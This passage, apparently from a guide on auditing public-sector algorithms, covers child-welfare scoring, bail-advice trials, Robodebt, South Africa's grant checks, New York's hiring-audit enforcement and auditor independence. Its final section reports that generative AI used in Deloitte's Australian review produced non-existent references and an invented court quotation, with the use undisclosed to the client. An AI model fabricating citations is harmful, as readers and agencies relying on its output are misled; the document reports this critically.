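The researchers conclude that staff reduced the tool's racial disparity, which is true compared with a system the county never ran. The racial gap in actual decisions was about the same before and after the launch.

The hypothetical rule would also have investigated more children (58%), which may explain part of its gap. But the tool gave the mandatory label to only 26% of children, and even there the gap was 11.7 points. So a rule that relied on the tool alone would probably have had a wider gap than the staff's, even with the same number of investigations.

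Another finding changed when the data were corrected. The first analysis found that the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff who used it. After the county supplied new records and explained which cases to exclude, the tool was two points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. Auditors should have the agency confirm the records and exclusions before publishing such a comparison.

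### Trials published since 2025

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, covering 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20, and they consulted it in at least 73% of those cases.

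Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families overall, and they did not mechanically follow the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score summarised a family's history, which let the teams pay more attention to what had changed.

This trial provides stronger evidence than the Allegheny studies because it randomised who got the score and used hospital data from outside the agency. But the main index of harm fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had not specified that index before the trial. Racial effects are uncertain because fewer than 4% of the children were Black. The study also belongs to a research programme co-led by the tool's developer, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

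*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Utah that randomly determined whether judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score with advice on releasing people after arrest. The analysis covers 9,855 cases. Judges required defendants to pay cash bail for their release, against the tool's advice, in 52.7% of all cases without the score and 46.1% of those with it. Among cases where the tool advised release without bail, judges set bail in about 80% without the score and 72% with it.

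When the tool advised release in the trial, judges who saw the advice followed it 28% of the time, while judges who had not seen it made the same decision 20% of the time. The estimated effect of the advice was therefore about eight percentage points, but an auditor with only a log of scores and decisions could mistake the whole 28% for the tool's influence.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending across 22 studies. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the trials deserve more weight.

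### Whether human review is a safeguard

Many laws permit a risky system if a person makes or reviews the decision. Ben Green, a researcher on government and technology, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to wrong advice and override good advice, and they do both more often for some groups than for others. A promise of human review can then make a bad system look acceptable, while the official at the end of the process takes the blame for choices that managers and vendors made.

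Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would review the justification and the evidence before the agency could adopt the system.

The best argument for human review is that it has caught errors in practice. Allegheny's staff noticed many scores that were too low, and Colorado's teams appear to have used the score well without simply following it. In both places, staff had information the software lacked. A clerk who sees only a name, an amount and an "approve" button has no such information, so these results cannot justify relying on her to catch errors.

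*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to improve review:

- Officials record their own judgement before they see the recommendation.
- They give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.
- The agency limits their workload so that they have time to think.
- Auditors check a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

Requiring reasons for both is particularly sensible. If disagreeing takes a written report and agreeing takes one click, tired officials will agree.

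Green's demand for evidence is reasonable even for someone more optimistic about human review. An agency could take 200 closed files, put a wrong score on 40 of them and ask caseworkers to decide all 200 as usual. If they correct only 10 of the 40, the agency should not describe their review as a reliable safeguard. Staff may be more careful in a test than on a busy day, so the correction rate in normal work could be lower.

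### Robodebt and the question of lawfulness

Reviewers can also apply an unlawful rule conscientiously. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the fortnightly income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no other evidence, the agency could spread the annual figure evenly over the year and demand repayment.

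Suppose a man earned A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, lost his job and claimed benefits for the remaining 16. He correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. The agency divides his annual income of A$13,000 by 26 and gets A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the agency concludes that it overpaid him by A$175 each fortnight, or A$2,800 in total, although he owes nothing.

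The arithmetic was correct, as it was in the averaging program in Lena's city, but the law required using the actual income from each period. The Royal Commission's 2023 report shows that several checks came close to finding the problem.

| Check | What it produced | Why the scheme continued |
|---|---|---|
| Internal legal advice, 2014 | A warning that averaging might not comply with the law | The proposal that went to cabinet stated that no change in the law was needed |
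| Replies from claimants | Payslips that could correct the average | Some people missed the letters or no longer had payslips from years earlier |
| Ombudsman, 2017 | Criticism of how the agency treated and informed people | Officials misled the ombudsman's office, and its report did not settle whether averaging was lawful |
| Tribunal, from 2017 | Decisions that an average alone could not prove a debt | The decisions were unpublished and applied to one person each, and the agency did not appeal |
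| Outside law firm, 2018 | Draft advice that the method was unlawful | The social services department never had the draft finalised |

In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts.

The individual appeals were the check an auditor could most easily have used. Each winner had one debt cancelled, but the tribunal's reasons applied to everyone whose debt was calculated the same way. Auditors should read successful appeals for reasons that could affect other people, and ask for all legal advice on the system, including drafts. They should also have a lawyer compare each calculation with the statute, and check who has to prove what, because Robodebt left people to disprove debts that the agency had not established.

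### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults under 60 with little or no income. Software checks applicants against government databases and queries their banks about how much money came in. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria declared both checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025).

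The bank check rejected anyone who received more than R624 in a month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that this money could be a loan or held for someone else. A woman whose neighbour had no bank account could lose the grant by receiving R700 on his behalf. The software would have added up her deposits correctly, but the judge held that "income" meant regular money from work, business or investments.

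The databases were often out of date, so people could be rejected because of a job or student grant they no longer had. Applicants could appeal, but the rules barred new evidence, so the woman could not have submitted a letter from her neighbour. The government conceded that this procedure was too narrow.

If people cannot submit the evidence that would correct a mistake, a high rate of failed appeals proves very little about whether an agency's first decisions were right, though the agency might present it as proof that they were.

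The number of wrongly rejected people is uncertain. The campaigners relied on a 2021 estimate that the system rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. Researchers had inferred this from the age of the unemployment data, without checking a sample of rejected applicants. The rules have also changed since then.

The judgment's figures show why auditors need to look at people who never reach the software. In April 2022, the government made applications online-only and lowered the income limit.

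| | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

The share of applications approved did not change between March and April 2022, so the immediate fall in recipients came from fewer applications. Wits University attributes the fall to the new digital process. Online access could have contributed, but so could the lower income limit or a delay in reapplying. By March 2023 most of the applications had returned, but the share approved was ten percentage points lower, even though the income limit had risen to R624. These figures are consistent with stricter vetting, but they do not show how many rejected people were eligible.

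Between 10% and 15% of approved applicants went unpaid each month, a failure that an audit of eligibility decisions would miss.

Twala accepted that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, but found that the state was using the checks to exclude eligible people and save money. He ordered the government to accept applications at its offices and to accept new evidence when applicants appeal. The government appealed the ruling, arguing that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Its judgment was still pending on 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the delay is holding up the policy meant to replace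 the grant.

### Whether a simpler method would work as well

A lawful system may still be a poor way to achieve its aim. To judge this, auditors need its results, which the Dutch police lacked for iTrechter, and a fair comparison. Lena's city investigates 900 people because of its score and finds 360 incorrect claims, far more than random checks would find. Checking 900 people at random would find about 54, since 6% of all claims are incorrect, and checking 900 random people with irregular incomes would find about 105.

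But suppose a one-page checklist written by experienced caseworkers would find 330 incorrect claims. The score would then find only 30 more. At €500 each, they are worth €15,000, so a €60,000 annual licence would be hard to justify. The city should also compare the score with ways of preventing the errors.

Results for one tool do not carry over to another. *Man and machine* describes a simulation in which a machine-learned model could have prevented up to 24.7% of crime by defendants awaiting trial. It also describes a trial in which advice from the simpler Public Safety Assessment was wrong more often than judges deciding alone were.

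Accurate predictions may not help an agency choose whom to assist. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, not whether intervening would change the outcome. Suppose a city can help 100 families at risk of eviction. Of the 100 families with the highest scores, 60 would lose their homes without help and 58 with it. Of another 100 with medium scores, 30 would lose their homes without help and 15 with it. The score correctly ranks the families by risk, but a city that helps those with the highest scores would prevent two evictions when it could have prevented 15.

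## Acting on the report and checking the auditors

Many people who rely on an audit read only its conclusion, so the main limits belong there and not in an appendix. Suppose a firm audits the improved fraud score in Lena Novak's city and concludes: "The score is accurate and treats all groups fairly." The firm's evidence supports something much narrower:

> In 2025, version 2.1 of the score, at a threshold of 60, flagged 600 of 8,000 claimants in group A (7.5%) and 300 of 2,000 in group B (15%). The gap is 7.5 percentage points (95% interval: 5.8 to 9.2). According to the city's investigators, 40% of the flagged claims in each group were incorrect. The true shares would differ if investigators judged the same mistakes more harshly in group B. The auditors did not examine disability, caseworkers' decisions or whether the city may lawfully use irregular income. The city paid for the audit and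 commented on a draft.

A council member who reads this version learns that the score flags group B twice as often, which the word "fairly" hid. The table lists what a report should state and what readers may get wrong if the report leaves it out.

| The report states | Without it, readers may |
|---|---|
| Software version and threshold | Apply the result to a system that has since changed |
| Period and people covered | Assume it holds for other years, offices or groups |
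| Questions left out | Take silence as approval |
| Measures, with the counts behind them | Be unable to calculate any other measure |
| Uncertainty | Mistake a small sample for proof of equal treatment |
| Who paid, chose the questions and saw drafts | Overestimate the auditors' freedom |
| What evidence would change the conclusion | Not know which assumption to check first |

Auditors tend to leave information about themselves out of their reports. *Audit Cards* (2025), which drew on interviews with ten experts on AI evaluation, found that many reports lack details about how the evaluators were selected and trained. One reason is that some writers think the technical details are enough to prove quality, although a reader can't tell from correct formulas whether the client picked the data.

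### From recommendation to repair

An agency can accept a recommendation to "improve monitoring" and then do almost nothing, because nobody has defined when the work is finished. A better recommendation specifies who is responsible, the deadline and the evidence required: "By 1 March 2027, the head of income support will publish the monthly flag rates for each group since January 2025, and the auditors will recalculate three of those months from the raw records."

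In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people who worked on algorithm audits or related issues, mostly in the United States. Of the 43 auditors who described their unmet needs, 65% lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. About 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the organisation did not make, though this figure does not show what share of recommendations organisations did not carry out.

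Repairs need testing too. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations uses the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that gives jobseekers demerit points, and suspends, cuts or cancels their benefits, if they miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. In July 2023 the department identified two faults that had wrongly penalised 1,165 people since 2018, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025). While fixing them, its technical staff introduced another fault that wrongly penalised 73 more people.

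Someone also needs the power to suspend a system and must check that it stops. In September 2024 a DEWR official paused one type of cancellation because the software was not following the law. Another 45 people still lost their payments before the department found the mistake itself. It could have tested the pause by running invented cases through the software and confirming that no cancellation reached the payment system. An agency should also decide in advance which findings require a pause, or it may take months to act, as the Dutch probation service did with OXREC.

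Besides correcting the software, the agency should search its records for everyone the fault affected, reverse the wrong decisions, return the money and delete false entries such as "fraud found". If it waits for people to come forward and only one in 20 does, the other 19 get nothing.

Some events should lead to new testing before the next scheduled audit:

- The agency changes the threshold, an input or the software version.
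- The vendor changes hands or replaces one of its own suppliers.
- Staff start using the score for a different kind of case.
- Parliament changes the benefit rules.
- Appeals succeed more often, or one appeal reveals a fault that could affect many people.

The amount of testing can vary with the type of change. If the city lowers its threshold from 60 to 55, an analyst can recalculate the flag rates from stored scores in an afternoon, but a new supplier's model needs a new validation study.

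### Periodic audits and continuous monitoring

If auditors come every December, a fault that begins in February can continue for ten months. Under continuous monitoring, software recalculates a few figures every day or month and alerts staff when one moves outside a set range.

Frequent checks can miss faults because each covers few people. Lena's city scores about 167 people from group B a month and normally flags about 25 of them. The number varies by chance and will be between 16 and 34 in about 95% of months. A fault that raised the flag rate from 15% to 20% would produce about 33 flags a month, still within that range. Over three months, the normal range is about 59 to 91 and the fault would produce about 100 flags, so staff would probably notice it. They would also have to deal with false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a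 year is 46%.

A monitor requires staff time as well as a licence fee. If it produces 20 alerts a year and each takes two days to investigate, the city needs 40 days of staff time. If the city doesn't provide that time, staff will learn to dismiss the alerts. A full audit costs more at once, but auditors can find errors that a monitor would miss, because they can read case files and compare the calculation with the law. For example, the city's program that averages annual earnings would overcharge people every month while its monthly figures stayed steady.

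Someone also has to check the monitor. An auditor can feed it a copy of last month's data in which the threshold for group B is five points lower, and see whether it raises an alert. Alerts should go to someone outside the team that runs the score, and the city should record every alert that staff dismiss, with the reason.

Vendors of monitoring software have an interest in recommending it, and firms that sell yearly audits have an interest in recommending against it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool that their firm, Eticas.ai, built to automate New York City's bias audits, and offer lessons for other cities and states drafting similar laws. Their experience is relevant, but a law requiring more frequent checks would also enlarge their market.

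It makes sense for most agencies to monitor a few simple counts themselves and commission a full audit every few years, or sooner after a major change. The firm that supplies the monitoring tool should not carry out the audit, because it would be judging its own product.

### How New York City checked its bias audits

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City's consumer protection department, DCWP, had enforced Local Law 144, which requires audits of hiring software. The state's audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, the first two years of enforcement. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state auditors interviewed city staff, read the department's procedures, tested the complaint system and repeated one of its compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt write for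 DCI, a consultancy that sells help with the audits the law requires and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

DCWP reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it did not use the workbook or consult the office.

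The 17 are potential violations, and several may belong to one company, so they do not show that half of the companies broke the law. But both reviews probably missed the most basic violation, publishing no audit at all, because the 32 companies came from researchers' and campaigners' lists of employers that had published one.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but the complaint system did not work. The state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

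DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. The first argument is weak, because a department that rarely looks for violations and loses most complaints will have little evidence of them. DCWP agreed to carry out 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to track complaints from start to finish, use the technology office's expertise and ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

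It declined to study why it gets so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found. These refusals matter more than how many recommendations it accepted, because better complaint handling will not help applicants who do not know that software rejected them.

DCWP has acted on audit recommendations before. The New York City Comptroller, a separate office from the state's, followed up on an earlier audit of how DCWP enforced the city's sick leave law. It found that the department had carried out 19 of 21 recommendations and that the other two no longer applied. The state auditors could begin a similar follow-up by phoning 311 again.

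### Who pays the auditor, and who may read the report

Local Law 144 largely lets employers and auditors decide what makes an auditor independent. For *Auditing Work* (2024), researchers interviewed 16 people involved in the New York audits in the second half of 2023. Many had audited companies they already worked with. Some early audits were done by another department of the same employer, on the theory that this counted as independent. One auditor described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

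The auditors disagreed about whether they could also advise their clients. Two refused to call themselves auditors because they also gave advice, which they found more lucrative than auditing. Another argued that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. That may be true, but an auditor who helped design a client's data system will find it harder to report that the data are useless. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. An agency can hire one firm to prepare its records and another to audit them.

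Payment is a problem even when the auditor sells no extra services. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points to other industries in which auditors compromised their work because the audited company chose, paid or employed them. A firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to play down a serious fault. To remedy this, an audit office could choose the firm and set the questions, while the agency pays a fixed fee whatever the result.

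*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns companies that develop the most advanced AI, proposes that lead auditors hold no direct financial stake in the companies they audit. It also suggests public registers of auditors' affiliations and investments. People who recently worked for the company have useful knowledge, so they could work on narrow technical tasks but not lead the audit. Governments could apply the same rules to people who used to work for an agency or its vendor.

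Confidentiality makes weak audits hard to detect. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors to share their methods, only seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients, although 82% of auditors supported some publication in principle. An agency's contract with its auditors, like its contract with the vendor, should therefore allow publication, with exceptions only for personal data and specific security risks.

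### Missing standards

Only 7% of the auditors in the 2022 survey used a standard framework and set of tools. The survey reached few people outside the United States and Europe, and the field has grown since, but newer work describes a similar lack of agreement. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together. It identifies more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and over half of the documents do not specify who the auditor should be. More than 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals, so the review is better evidence of what researchers plan than of what auditors do for clients.

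*Auditing Work* recommends that governments define standards for algorithm auditors, and suggests an oversight body like the American board that supervises financial auditors. Accreditation was among the least popular of 13 policy options in the 2022 survey. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, worried that laws would define audits too narrowly. Her concern is reasonable, since a certificate would mean little if auditors only had to know how to calculate an impact ratio to get one.

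Governments can test auditors before auditing becomes a settled profession. An audit office could give every firm that wants government work the same invented case records and software, with ten faults hidden in them, and publish how many each firm found. The faults should include an unlawful rule and a missing group of people, so that a firm with only statisticians would do badly. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that traditional audit firms, standards bodies and investors are already shaping the field. A public test would give smaller firms a way to compete with well-known ones.

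### Deloitte's review in Australia

In December 2024, DEWR hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. Deloitte was asked to examine whether the policies, rules and software delivered the framework in line with social security law, identify urgent risks, compare the system with others, assess its governance and recommend changes. It was not asked to judge whether individual decisions were lawful. It also could not check live data and had only a limited view of older code. Although the main summary is called a "Statement of Assurance", Deloitte states in it that the work was advisory and not an audit under Australian standards.

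Deloitte concluded that it could not provide assurance that the framework worked as intended under the law and government policy. The law requires an official to decide, for example, whether a jobseeker had a reasonable excuse, but the reviewers found no sign that the software had ever allowed for such judgement. Two of the three incidents that the department had called "IT defects" were design flaws from 2018. The code had worked as its designers intended, but they had translated the rules wrongly.

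The firm was less careful with its error rate. It reported that the three incidents had affected 1,326 people in five years, a "detected error rate" of less than 0.01%, and argued that this did not justify suspending the whole framework. The rate is that low only if the same person counts as a new case every month. The 1,326 people are 0.2% of one month's caseload of about 640,000.

Deloitte's figure includes only errors that somebody noticed, and Deloitte itself found that the department had no enforced process for reviewing individual decisions. About 195,000 people had their payments suspended in the last quarter of 2024. If a random check had found that 5% of those suspensions were wrong, that would have meant almost 10,000 people wrongly suspended in that quarter alone. Deloitte also compared its figure with human error rates of 5% to 6.5% in manual data processing, but a typing error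 is not comparable to a wrongly stopped benefit.

In August 2025 a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found false references in the final report. Letters that DEWR later released list two books and an article that do not appear to exist. Deloitte also gave the wrong title for a real article and cited it to support a point about software design, although the article argued against excessive welfare conditions. According to CFO Dive, the report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte's summary of *Amato*, the Federal Court case on Robodebt, also contained errors.

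The department had agreed to Deloitte using AI to analyse the software's code. It had not been told that the firm also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and complete citations. Deloitte said this had probably contributed to the errors. On 8 September the department demanded back the final instalment, A$97,587.11, which Deloitte agreed to repay, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a repost of a press article. In an apology that October, the firm's Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, admitted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte (2025)).

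Deloitte delivered corrected versions on 26 September, after what it called an independent review under its own chief risk officer. In the final report's methodology, it disclosed the agreed use of AI on the code. The correction note in the Statement of Assurance mentions wrong citations but not AI. The department published another corrected version of the final report in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

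At least one error remained after the first round of corrections. The September Statement calculates the average number of people suspended per month by dividing a three-month total by four, which gives 48,667. Dividing by three gives about 64,900.

The invented references do not undermine the figures of 1,326 affected people and 45 cancellations after the pause, which come from the department's own records. Other findings rest on different evidence, so two responses to the report are too sweeping. Deloitte and the department maintain that the findings and recommendations are unchanged, while an academic quoted by RealKM objected that nobody could trust recommendations built on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology".

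Austaxpolicy's *Final report targeted compliance framework assurance review* says the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that cancellations under the framework were unlawful, which also supports the conclusion that the system conflicts with the law. Deloitte's contract had excluded this legal question.

The comparison with good regulatory practice relies more on academic literature, so it deserves the least trust until someone has checked each source. The detailed findings about the code are harder to judge because outsiders cannot see the code or reproduce the AI-assisted analysis. The department could ask another firm to trace a sample of penalties from the statute to the software and back, without using Deloitte's notes.
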